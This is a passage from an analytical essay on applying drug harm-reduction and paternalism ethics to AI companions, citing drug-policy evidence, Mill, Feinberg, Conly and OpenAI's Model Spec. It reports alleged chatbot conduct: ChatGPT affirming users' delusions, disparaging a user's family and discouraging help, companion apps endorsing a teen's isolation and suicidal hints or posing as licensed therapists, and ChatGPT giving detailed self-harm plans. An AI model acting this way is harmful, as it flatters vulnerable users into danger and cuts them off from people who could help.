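Stacey McKenna of the R Street Institute, a think tank, disputes the finding on deaths in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments*. McKenna points out that Packham left out exchanges that opened and then closed. If they closed because need had fallen, the remaining exchanges would be in the worst-hit places. Some exchanges had also operated unofficially before their recorded opening dates. McKenna's most serious objection is that fentanyl reached different areas at different times.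 Local health workers who expected it may have pushed for an exchange, and deaths would then have risen after the opening whether or not the exchange contributed.

Packham found no sign that deaths were already rising faster in the counties that later opened exchanges, which counts against the idea that exchanges opened where things were getting worse. But fentanyl could have reached a county in the same year its exchange opened, and Packham's controls for statewide changes would miss a difference between neighboring counties. The increase in deaths is a serious warning, but its cause is still uncertain.

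Exchanges have also changed, so even if the older ones increased deaths, today's might not. Packham says over half provide naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. By 2019, 94% of US exchanges offered overdose training with access to naloxone, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs*.

### Methadone and supervised injection

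Replacing heroin with a prescribed opioid has some of the strongest evidence in the field. The Carlat Report's *Opioid Agonist Treatment and Decreased Mortality* summarizes an analysis by Santo and colleagues of 15 randomized trials and 36 cohort studies, with nearly 750,000 participants. People receiving the prescribed opioids methadone or buprenorphine died less than half as often as those not receiving them (rate ratio 0.47). Cohort studies can exaggerate such a benefit because people who stay in treatment may be more stable to begin with, but the difference here is large.

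The danger is greatest around changes in treatment. Michael Potts notes in a summary of the same analysis that death rates were six times higher in the four weeks after people stopped treatment than during it. An earlier review, *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (2017), found that the first four weeks on methadone were also risky, though the first weeks on buprenorphine were not. Some people probably stopped because they had already relapsed, so stopping may not have caused all the extra deaths. People also lose their tolerance for opioids, and a dose they once survived can then kill them. This physical cause has no clear equivalent in AI companions.

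Supervised consumption sites let people take their own drugs near staff who can respond to an overdose. Vancouver's Insite, which opened in 2003, was the first officially approved site in North America. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) reports that overdose deaths near Insite fell significantly after it opened, but that researchers found no change around a similar site in Sydney. Between 2017 and 2024, staff at Canada's federally approved sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses without a reported death on the premises.

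Results for whole populations are weaker. Garipy and colleagues found six studies from after 2016, all Canadian. The two with the best controls found no significant effect across Ontario or British Columbia, though the British Columbia study left out the neighborhood around Insite because nowhere else was comparable. A study in Edmonton found about six fewer deaths a month after the city's sites opened, but it had no control group.

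The sites' limited reach probably explains much of the gap, since they cover less than 1% of risky drug use in Ontario. If deaths are spread evenly across risky drug use, preventing every death at the sites would lower the total by less than 1%, far too little for these studies to detect. Most fatal overdoses happen in homes, to people using alone.

### Whether more safety encourages more risk

Naloxone is the clearest test of risk compensation, because it makes an overdose less likely to be fatal without making the drug any less attractive. Fischer, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, found that 98.3% of people survived when programs gave naloxone to people who use drugs. This figure is limited evidence of naloxone's effect, because many people survive an overdose without it and these studies had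 no untreated comparison group. Many programs also learned the outcome only when someone came back for a refill, and in studies that relied on this, the typical program had follow-up data on about a tenth of participants.

Laws that widen access to naloxone allow a better comparison because states passed them at different times. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts after these laws, and no measurable fall in deaths. Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?* quotes an explanation from an earlier draft of the paper, that each use had become less risky but people used opioids more often, which canceled the gain. In terms of MacCoun's formula, use rose just enough to leave total harm unchanged.

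Other economists got different results. In *With a Little Help from My Friends*, Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) linked the laws to a 9–10% reduction in opioid deaths, though the reduction appeared to come from states that had adopted them before 2011. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

*A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (Alexeev, 2026) later identified incorrect dates for the laws, invalid statistical tests and internet search data of unverifiable origin. After correcting the errors, Alexeev found that the laws did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. Alexeev told Filter that the result was "a very precise zero" (*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*). This removes the main evidence that naloxone encourages riskier drug use, but it does not show that the laws reduced deaths,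 because emergency admissions are a different outcome.

Sex education raises the same worry, that teaching teenagers about condoms will encourage them to have sex. The usual alternative, teaching only abstinence, has a weak record. In 2007 the research firm Mathematica reported to Congress on a randomized trial of four abstinence programs with more than 2,000 young people. Several years after enrolling, 49% of both the program group and the control group had never had sex. In a national survey that Kohler, Manhart and Lafferty analyzed in 2008, teenagers who had received comprehensive sex education were less likely to report a pregnancy than those who had received none, and no more likely to have had sex, though the survey shows only a correlation.

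Teaching abstinence can work. A 2010 study by Jemmott, Jemmott and Fong tested it with 662 Black students in the sixth and seventh grades. Over two years, about a third of the students taught to delay sex started having it, compared with almost half of those taught about general health. The course encouraged students to wait until they were ready, without insisting on marriage or disparaging condoms. Children may benefit from advice to wait before they start an activity and from safety advice once they have started.

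Opponents also object that harm reduction condones the activity. In part, this is a prediction that people will take official help as approval and do the activity more. Evidence from naloxone and sex education gives that prediction little support. But someone can accept that evidence and still think a government should not hand out equipment for injecting heroin. Data cannot settle this moral objection, which is part of the wider debate over interfering with people's choices.

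### E-cigarettes and "light" cigarettes

Tobacco is a closer parallel to AI companions than heroin is, because legal companies sell it and profit when people use more. Marlatt had already noted that some smokers stay on nicotine gum or patches indefinitely as a safer habit. E-cigarettes extend the idea by delivering nicotine without burning tobacco, since the burning produces most of the toxic substances in smoke. In a trial of 886 smokers in England, published in 2019, Hajek and colleagues found that 18.0% of those given e-cigarettes had quit smoking after a year, compared with 9.9% of those given products such as patches and gum. Among those who quit, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9% of the other group were still using their nicotine products.

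Smokers probably gain a lot by switching from cigarettes to vaping, but teenagers who have never smoked don't get that benefit. In a US government survey, the share of high school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. The product that helped adults quit also attracted a large group of new users, many of whom did not smoke. Whether total harm went up or down depends on how many of them would otherwise have smoked, and on the long-term effects of vaping, which are still uncertain.

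"Light" cigarettes are a much worse case, because the reduction in harm was largely an illusion. Manufacturers put holes in the filters to let in air and dilute the smoke, so testing machines, which took puffs of a fixed size, recorded less tar and nicotine. Smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine took deeper or more frequent puffs, and often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that decades of such design changes had brought no meaningful benefit to public health.

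The label also led some worried smokers to switch to light cigarettes when they might otherwise have quit. In MacCoun's terms, harm per smoker barely fell while the number of smokers stayed higher than it would have been. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major tobacco companies had known this and deceived the public. A 2009 law barred companies from using words such as "light" and "mild" without regulators' permission.

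A safer cigarette was a reasonable idea, but the companies chose what to advertise, and the official test measured how a machine smoked instead of how people did. A companion company could repeat the mistake by advertising how well its chatbot answers scripted questions about suicide. Such a test would reveal little about a user who has talked to the same companion every night for six months.

### Where the analogy with drugs breaks down

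The people who run a needle exchange earn nothing from heroin. A companion company decides how its product behaves and usually earns more when people use it more, so it has a reason to prefer safeguards that don't reduce use or that attract new customers. For example, a safety badge on a companion for teenagers might reassure parents who would otherwise refuse. The company would benefit from the extra users, but under MacCoun's formula they could add to total harm. Someone other than the company therefore needs to measure both the harm and the amount of use.

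A company's control over its AI companion also makes the product easier to improve. Health workers cannot change what is in street heroin, so they try to make the needle, the place and the response to an overdose safer. A company can change every copy of its companion in a single update, whereas the makers of the safer pub glass could not change glasses already on the shelf. A good safeguard would reach every conversation on that product, while supervised sites reach less than 1% of risky drug use in Ontario. The safeguard would still not reach anyone who had moved to another app.

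It is less clear what a company should remove. Nobody wants a dirty needle, so replacing it takes away nothing the user values. With companions, the part that appeals to users may also be the part that puts them at risk. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots were more engaging at first and also produced more attachment. A less warm companion would be more like methadone than a clean needle, because it would be a less satisfying substitute that some people would reject. Other dangerous behaviors, such as agreeing with a delusion or encouraging someone to hide suicidal thoughts from their family, are easier to separate from what users like, and few users would miss them.

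Keeping in contact raises a similar problem. A person who returns to a needle exchange meets a health worker at little risk, while returning to a companion means using the product again. A company could describe anything that brings users back as a way of keeping vulnerable people within reach of help, even if no human ever talks to them. To copy this part of needle exchange, a companion would have to put users in touch with someone outside the app.

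The biggest obstacle to applying harm reduction to AI companions is that nobody has agreed on how to measure harm. Researchers on needle exchange can count infections and deaths, though they still disagree about what caused them. Researchers on companions have to weigh loneliness, emotional dependence, lost time with friends, and rare delusions and suicides, without a common unit. No one can yet calculate whether a change to Replika would cut harm from 10 units to 6, as in the example. If companies choose their own measure, they can choose one that improves easily, such as the number of times the app displays a crisis line.

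Drug policy also mostly treats less use as a good thing. But a housebound person who uses an AI companion less could lose evening conversations that make the day more bearable. A drop in use would be much better news among people who had been neglecting their friends, and counting users or hours cannot distinguish between the two cases.

An AI companion has an identifiable seller, whom a regulator can order to fix or withdraw it. Product recall is therefore a possible public health alternative to harm reduction for companions, though it was never available for street heroin.

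## When restricting people for their own good is justified

Few people object to protecting a child or a confused adult, but philosophers disagree about whether to restrict competent adults who know the risk and want to take it. For AI companions, the justification for restricting users depends largely on whether their attachment counts as voluntary, and the answer differs between a teenager, a lonely adult and someone with delusions. Some safeguards can be justified without settling this dispute, because they only stop a product from doing things its users never agreed to.

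### Mill's principle and its exceptions

Most of the debate starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He meant this to limit social pressure as well as law, though anyone may still warn, argue or plead. The principle protects conduct that affects only the person acting, or that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". It does not apply to children or to anyone who still needs to be cared for.

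In a later chapter, Mill imagines someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may seize them, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide. Mill makes exceptions for a child, for a delirious person, and for someone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that keeps them from thinking clearly. Absorption could describe a person who has been talking to an AI companion all night, but it could also describe anyone newly in love, so the exception needs a stricter test than intensity of feeling.

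Mill was more willing to regulate sellers. He argued that requiring a warning label on poison does not violate anyone's liberty, because any buyer would want to know what is in the bottle. He called the interest of alcohol dealers in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified restricting them, but not banning their trade, because other customers relied on them for legitimate uses. By the same reasoning, a state could forbid companies from offering AI companions that plead with users to stay online, while leaving adults free to talk to companions for as long as they like.

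In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against restricting people for their own good. The first is that people usually know their own interests better than officials do, so compulsion tends to do more harm than good. This supports only a presumption against interference, since officials are sometimes right. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice is poor. Evidence that AI companions harm people would weaken the first argument but not the second, which is one reason better research may not end the disagreement.

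### Paternalism and ordinary product safety

Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. Laws that require truthful information are not paternalistic on this definition, because a borrower loses no real freedom by learning the true interest rate on a loan. For the same reason, a notice that an AI companion is a machine would not be paternalistic, though it might be if it appeared so often that it spoiled the conversation.

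Sometimes a state restricts one group to protect another. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and gives the example of banning the manufacture of cigarettes. He thinks it would be hypocritical to treat such a ban like a ban on pollution, because smokers choose to smoke, while a factory's neighbors have no choice about breathing its fumes. A law that stopped companies from offering romantic companions to willing adults would be impure paternalism, and its supporters would have to defend it as such.

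Companions can also harm people in ways they did not accept. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) examines seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2025. One concerns Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old who believed he had invented a way to travel faster than light. ChatGPT allegedly praised the theory as "groundbreaking", and Irwin later spent 63 days in inpatient psychiatric care. No court had ruled on these allegations when the paper was written. If they are true, ChatGPT reinforced a delusion, which Irwin had not agreed to by using a chatbot. A rule against such behavior is closer to a food safety standard than to a ban on smoking, and Mill's harm principle supports it directly.

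A user's cooperation does not amount to consent when the user is mistaken about what the chatbot is doing. A company might reply that the user wrote half of the conversation and could have stopped at any time, but that is a good reply only if the user understood what the chatbot was doing.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, tried to reconcile Mill with the many protective laws that most people accept. His *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Compulsion, false information, excitement, alcohol and immaturity can make a choice less voluntary. In Feinberg's view, the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or stop them briefly to find out whether it is. This view became known as soft paternalism. Feinberg opposed hard paternalism, which overrides informed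 choices.

Feinberg illustrates the difference with a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, the state may withhold it, because the patient has not chosen to take something harmful. If the patient wants the injury itself, the request is so strange that the state may presume the patient is disturbed until an impartial panel finds otherwise. The hardest case is a patient who knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg would generally let this patient decide, unless the danger was so extreme that it cast doubt on the choice. For smoking, he would allow constant, graphic reminders of the risks and even taxes, but not a ban.

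The widowed adult who knowingly prefers the company of an AI resembles the patient who accepts the risk, and the known danger is much smaller. Feinberg adds that how reasonable a risk is depends partly on how much the goal matters to the person and whether they could reach it more safely. A housebound person may have no safer way to get conversation at midnight.

Feinberg later made the standard more flexible, as Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. A choice only has to be "voluntary enough", and the more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. This standard is useful for AI companions because it applies to particular acts, so nobody has to declare a person incompetent. A drunk and unhappy user may be acting voluntarily enough when flirting with a chatbot, but not when asking it about methods of suicide.

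Arneson thinks Feinberg was still wrong to rule out hard paternalism. Interferences range from seat belt laws to a theocracy that dictates how everyone lives. Arneson argues that insisting on the right to choose is "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the person stands to lose a great deal. Thaddeus Pope, whose dissertation also defends some hard paternalism, sets strict conditions for it. Among other things, the evidence must be strong, the harm must be significant, there must be no less restrictive alternative that is morally preferable, and the person must usually have little at stake in the activity. A short compulsory pause might meet Pope's conditions if there were good evidence that it prevented serious harm. Taking away a companion that someone regards as a partner would be much harder to justify, because that person has a great deal at stake.

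### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly makes a broader case for hard paternalism, arguing that people reason too badly for their choices to deserve so much deference. Americans know that smoking is dangerous, yet about 20% of adults still smoked when Conly was writing, despite warnings and high prices. Conly would therefore ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and control how much debt people can take on. Conly thinks many ordinary mistakes are like mistaking antifreeze for a sports drink, where a decent person would grab a friend's arm if the friend wouldn't listen.

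Conly also denies that a clear line separates soft from hard paternalism, because being informed is a matter of degree. A motorcyclist may know the accident statistics without vividly imagining life after a brain injury. Soft paternalism permits almost any restriction if this motorcyclist counts as uninformed, and very few if not. Conly would instead compare each measure's benefits with its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people it restricts.

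This argument applies best to a user who wants close friendships, knows the companion is taking up the time they would need for them, and carries on anyway. More information probably wouldn't help this user. The argument applies less well to someone who mainly wants to spend time with the companion, because Conly aims to stop people from defeating their own goals. If officials treated the wish for a companion as proof of bad reasoning, no user could count as choosing well.

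Someone who accepted Conly's whole argument could still oppose a ban for adults on present evidence, because the costs and benefits are both too uncertain for a cost–benefit test to justify one.

Dworkin takes a position between Feinberg and Conly. He argues that rational people know they are sometimes weak or confused, so they would agree in advance to some restrictions as a kind of insurance. Odysseus did this when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Dworkin thinks people would accept such limits mainly for choices that are dangerous and hard to reverse, such as taking addictive drugs, and would agree to a waiting period before suicide.

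Whether a restriction is justified also depends on what it takes away. Requiring seat belts does not interfere with driving, but a ban on mountain climbing could remove something central to a climber's life. Many companion users might willingly set a nightly limit that they could not undo until morning, but they are much less likely to all agree to a permanent ban.

### Whether attachment to a companion is voluntary

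Attachment might be involuntary because the user has been deceived. Bélisle-Pipon describes a "therapeutic misconception", in which people overestimate what a chatbot can do for their mental health. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered mathematics that could break security systems. According to his lawsuit, he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional, and it kept reassuring him. Brooks was evidently trying to check his beliefs, but he relied on the product that was encouraging them.

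But strong feelings alone do not show that a user is deceived. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register et al., 2026) compares companion use to reading a novel or playing a game of make-believe. One woman, Ayrin, who had customized ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, said that she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. Another person, who used a chatbot to imitate someone who had died, said that they "just wanted to pretend". People cry at films without believing the characters are real, and a grieving user may likewise know that the chatbot is not the person they lost.

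But a user can know that a companion is a machine and still misunderstand why it behaves as it does. Someone who enjoys hearing that the companion missed them may not realize that the company benefits when they stay longer. Voinea and colleagues hold companies responsible for foreseeable harm because they can monitor and change a chatbot after release, and because they design companions to blur fiction and reality. A novelist, by contrast, can't rewrite the next chapter when a reader loses interest. Such deception is a reason to require disclosure and forbid manipulative behavior, but not to stop people who understand the arrangement from using a companion.

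Dependence raises a different problem, because a dependent person may know all the facts. Dworkin distinguishes three smokers: one who doesn't know the risks, one who knows them but gives them too little weight, and one who wants to quit but can't. Coercion is easiest to defend for the smoker who wants to quit, since it helps them do what they have already decided to do. A companion user who wants to cut down but can't would likewise benefit from a limit that is hard to override. But a compulsory limit would also restrict people who don't want to cut down. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but even they may not have wanted to stop. People also depend on spouses and friends, so reliance alone can't make an attachment involuntary.

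A crisis can make a choice involuntary for a few hours. Feinberg would let a police officer restrain a man who is about to chop off his own hand, then have a tribunal establish whether he is calm and competent. His argument supports interrupting a suicidal user and bringing in another person, but not barring the user from companions for years afterwards. It also depends on someone staying to find out what is wrong, which a chatbot doesn't do if it just ends the conversation.

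These considerations apply differently to three kinds of user:

- **A minor.** Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognize their wisdom. That makes interference easier to defend, but it still needs a reason. Feinberg points out that nobody should stop a child from walking home along a safe street. With so little evidence on minors, the burden of proof matters a great deal. On Mill's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes it, the burden falls on those who oppose protecting a child and on those who want to restrict a competent adult. The same thin evidence could therefore justify a restriction at 13 but not at 30. Teenagers approaching adulthood are harder to place, because, as Feinberg notes, people who never make their own decisions don't learn to make them well.
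- **A lonely adult.** Loneliness reduces a person's options without necessarily distorting their beliefs. Someone may turn to a companion reluctantly and still know what they are doing. Removing the companion would leave them with one option fewer.
- **A person with delusions.** Someone who believes that the chatbot is a god is like the patient who thinks a harmful drug is safe. Soft paternalism permits interference, and even Mill would probably agree. But the reason is the false belief, not the diagnosis. A person with schizophrenia may use a companion without any delusion about it, while Brooks reportedly had no psychiatric history at all.

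### Isolation and relational autonomy

Feinberg examines the quality of a single choice. Some ethicists object that people govern their lives with the help of relatives and friends, who question their plans and notice when something is wrong. On this view, called relational autonomy, a person who loses those relationships loses some ability to govern their own life, even if every choice that led to the loss was voluntary.

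Bélisle-Pipon applies this idea to companions. When Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who later died by suicide, received loving messages from his father, ChatGPT allegedly described them as "emotional optics maneuvering". It allegedly advised another user, Hannah Madden, to turn away police her family had asked to check on her. If so, the chatbot helped shut out the people most likely to challenge it.

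But if isolation by itself made people unable to govern their own lives, officials could also interfere with a nun in an enclosed order, a couple who see nobody else, or an adult who has cut off an abusive family. Officials might mistake an unusual relationship for an unfree one. Mill defended people's freedom to live in ways that others think "foolish, perverse, or wrong" because majorities so often make this mistake.

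The evidence that companions displace human relationships is also limited. *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* (Babu, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) takes the risk seriously but calls it a prediction that still needs long-term studies. If someone was isolated before they downloaded the app, deleting it won't restore their relationships.

A regulator can apply relational autonomy without deciding how many friends an adult should have. It could forbid companions from disparaging a user's family or discouraging the user from seeking help, since those rules govern the product and not how the user lives. Relational autonomy is also a reason to fund visits, transport and social groups for isolated people, which would add relationships without taking anything away.

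### Tests from public health ethics

Public health ethics offers more practical tests, which officials can use while philosophers still disagree. In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) propose five conditions for justifying a policy that overrides liberty or another moral value. These conditions can be applied to Bélisle-Pipon's proposal for compulsory cut-offs when people use chatbots excessively.

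The policy must first be effective, meaning it will probably protect health. Heavy users tend to be lonelier, but no trial has shown that cutting their use helps, and they could switch to another app. The policy must also be proportionate, meaning its benefits outweigh the lost liberty and any other harm. A cut-off might help a student who is missing classes but harm a housebound person who has nobody else to talk to.

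Necessity means that no less troubling policy would achieve the goal. For instance, Childress and colleagues would offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment before resorting to detention. Supporters of coercion need good reasons to think milder measures would fail, but don't always have to try them first. For AI companions, the milder measures include limits users set themselves. Least infringement means making the restriction as small as possible, perhaps a half-hour pause instead of a two-day lockout. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) argues that these two conditions are logically equivalent, and in practice both favor the mildest policy that works.

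Finally, public justification requires officials to explain the policy to the people it affects. Childress and colleagues also want those people to help shape it. For AI companions, that would mean consulting users as well as bereaved families.

On current evidence, a compulsory cut-off for all adults fails the effectiveness condition. A rule that companions must not encourage suicide easily meets the conditions, because it protects people at serious risk and barely restricts anyone else. Childress and colleagues give no formula for deciding cases between these two. Conly could accept the effectiveness and proportionality conditions, which together resemble a cost–benefit test, but the other conditions give liberty extra weight.

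The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published a simpler tool in 2007, called the intervention ladder. It ranks policies by how much they interfere with choice, and policies on higher rungs need stronger justification. The table lists the rungs from bottom to top, with a possible policy for AI companions at each.

| Rung | Possible companion policy |
|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Collect figures on crises and heavy use |
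| Provide information | Remind users that they are talking to a machine |
| Enable choice | Offer a crisis line, or a time limit that users can set |
| Change the default | Turn romantic role-play off until an adult turns it on |
| Use incentives | Give a discount to users who accept a daily limit |
| Use disincentives | Tax or charge more for heavy use |
| Restrict choice | Refuse romantic roles, or impose a daily cap |
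| Eliminate choice | Ban companions for minors or for everyone |

In-conversation safeguards are not always mild. A reminder provides information, but a compulsory pause restricts choice. The same policy can affect people very differently. If a chatbot stops playing romantic roles, someone who uses it for recipes will not notice, but someone who regards it as a partner may lose the relationship. A ban for minors removes their choice and also burdens adults, who may have to prove their age.

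The ladder ranks policies by how much they interfere, not by how well they work, so a lower rung is not automatically better. If reminders don't help a suicidal teenager, their mildness is not a reason to rely on them. Mill would also question the distinction between disincentives and restrictions, since he thought a tax meant to discourage drinking differed from prohibition only in degree. For someone who can't afford the higher price, the tax has the same result as prohibition.

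### When a company declines to provide a companion

A law that bans adults from using AI companions plainly interferes with their liberty. It is less clear that a company does so by deciding not to offer them. Dworkin's later definition of paternalism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers private parties and omissions. Under this definition, paternalism means interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes this will benefit them.

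Dworkin tests the definition on a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money. The father leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. He means to protect the child, but the child had no legal claim to the money, so he does not seem to interfere with anyone's liberty. Dworkin finds it harder to classify a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal.

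A company that has never offered romantic companions is like the father, because nobody has a claim to a product it chose not to build. The comparison is weaker when a company has encouraged people to form a relationship and then takes it away, because they have given it time, money and trust. The comparison also fails when a government orders the refusal. The government is then restricting the company to restrict its users, which is impure paternalism. Mill thought bans on selling a product mainly infringed the liberty of the buyer.

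Whether a refusal is paternalistic also depends on the company's motive. If a company refuses romantic role-play because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, it is not acting paternalistically, even if it tells users that the refusal is for their own good. But users lose just as much either way, so a refusal that isn't paternalistic can still be unfair or unwise.

Childress and colleagues give private organizations more freedom than governments, because private organizations don't have to justify themselves to the whole political community. They still expect these organizations to respect autonomy and privacy and to disclose conflicts of interest. A company could then decline a role without satisfying all five conditions, but it should say what it won't provide and should not describe a legal precaution as an act of care.

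### Stigma and fairness

Policies meant to protect vulnerable people can also demean them. Mill opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because it inconvenienced everyone and treated working people as children. But he made a much worse judgment of the same kind when he decided too easily that societies he called "backward" were not ready for liberty. He excluded them from his principle and accepted despotism over them if it improved them.

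Conly tries to avoid stigmatizing particular groups by attributing poor reasoning to everyone. A rule that applies to all users would not single out lonely or mentally ill people, but it would restrict many who were never in danger. Targeting a smaller group would restrict fewer people unnecessarily but bring back the stigma.

Babu and colleagues suggest sorting users by signs of risk instead. Their high-risk group is people who have severe social anxiety, have little offline support and use the companion for long periods at night. They would limit these people's sessions or hand them over to a human. This is fairer than restricting everyone with a particular diagnosis. But a company would have to infer people's anxieties and friendships from their private conversations, and long use at night might just mean that someone works shifts. People may also stop confiding in a companion if they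 know it is assessing them.

Restrictions also burden some users more than others. Babu and colleagues point out that the people companions could help most are often the most likely to substitute them for human contact. When a companion shuts down, a user on a waiting list for therapy may lose the only place where they talk about their problems, while a user with a therapist and close friends loses little. Childress and colleagues include the fair distribution of burdens among the basic considerations of public health, so a government that restricts companions for isolated people has some duty to offer them other support.

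Companies can misuse this argument to defend a bad product by saying its customers have nothing else. Isolated people have as much right as anyone to a companion that doesn't manipulate them, and they are less likely to have a friend who would notice if one did.

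## Refusal inside a conversation

The case for refusal depends on what the chatbot declines. Refusing to discuss a dangerous topic, such as methods of suicide, deprives the user of little and could save their life. Users lose more when the chatbot won't act as a romantic partner or therapist, and ending a chat can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. Researchers have only begun to study how users react, but the accounts they have collected show that people can experience any of these refusals as a rejection.

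### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document of rules describing how it intends its models to behave. The models do not always behave that way.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) states that a model must not encourage or enable self-harm. If a user asks for painless ways to die, the model should decline, express concern, give a crisis line number and offer to keep listening. It should respond similarly to hints. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should treat this as a possible sign of suicide risk and not name a shop.

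The model should also avoid endorsing delusions. If a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model should acknowledge the experience and ask whether the newscasters ever fail to mention what the user was thinking. This refusal is narrow because the model still discusses the belief and only declines to agree with it.

OpenAI does not rule out companionship for adults. Its models must not take part in a relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and they must not start flirting or push for more closeness. If a user admits to romantic feelings, the model should answer warmly that such feelings are natural, and fine as long as they don't harm the user's other relationships, but it should not claim to feel a special connection too. The rules don't clearly settle what the model should do when an adult who understands all this asks it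 to play a partner.

The rules for users aged 13 to 17 are stricter. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists romantic role-play and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior among the subjects that need extra care. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say models should refuse to take part in sexualized or violent immersive role-play with teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) goes further, saying the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes the company as adding that the model "shouldn't call itself a friend". These rules also address teenagers who come to depend on a chatbot as a friend, whom a ban on romance alone would have missed.

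In discussions of mental health, OpenAI's models "should never change or quit the conversation". If a user says they might kill themselves, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model changes the subject, or if it merely says that it isn't a therapist, recommends finding one and gives a hotline number.

OpenAI puts its rules on self-harm and human relationships at the highest level, where nobody can override them during a conversation. The rule against quitting ranks lower, so a company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can apparently change it. None of these rules bind companies that run companions on other models. A company that sells romantic companions can't tell its chatbot to decline the role without giving up much of its product.

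### The case for refusing

Chatbots that fail to refuse can encourage serious harm. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and talked with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Replika and two characters on Character.AI. As each teenager, Clark asked every chatbot to endorse two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher, and pressed for a clear answer. Clark reports 19 endorsements in 60 attempts, although the paper's tables add up to 20. The two companion apps, Replika and Nomi, together endorsed more than half of the ideas.

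All ten chatbots opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But three supported a depressed girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without detecting that she meant suicide. One companion described eternity as "a place where we could be together, free from pain and suffering". Nine supported her wish to stay in her room for a month without speaking to another person.

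This was a small pilot study with invented users, and newer models may do better, but it still shows a weakness in refusing by topic. The chatbots refused firmly when the danger had an obvious name, such as cocaine, but were much less reliable when it did not. The girl's plan to spend a month alone with AI friends involves no forbidden subject, yet it is one of the dangers most specific to companions. To refuse it, a chatbot has to judge how the plan would affect her in particular.

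Adding a warning to dangerous advice is a poor substitute for refusing to give it. Global News describes a 2025 test in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them about the risks, then gave them detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury. Harm reduction can make injecting drugs safer by providing clean needles, but it can't make helping someone plan a suicide safer.

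Declining a role can also be more honest than accepting it. Three of the chatbots in Clark's study claimed to be licensed therapists. Both companion apps and both Character.AI characters required users to confirm at sign-up that they were adults, but then agreed to counsel users who gave much younger ages. It is also more honest for a chatbot not to tell a teenager that it loves them, because saying so invites them to rely on a commitment that its maker can change at any time.

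Some advocates think companies should never let chatbots act as companions to children. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) quotes Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, as saying that companions "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency". The honesty argument is weaker for adults. Ayrin, the woman who had ChatGPT act as her boyfriend, would have learned nothing new from a reminder that it has no feelings, while a refusal to play the part would have ended the relationship.

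### How a refusal unfolds

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how users experience refusals. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten professionals. They divide a refusal into five stages, beginning with what the user expects before anything goes wrong.

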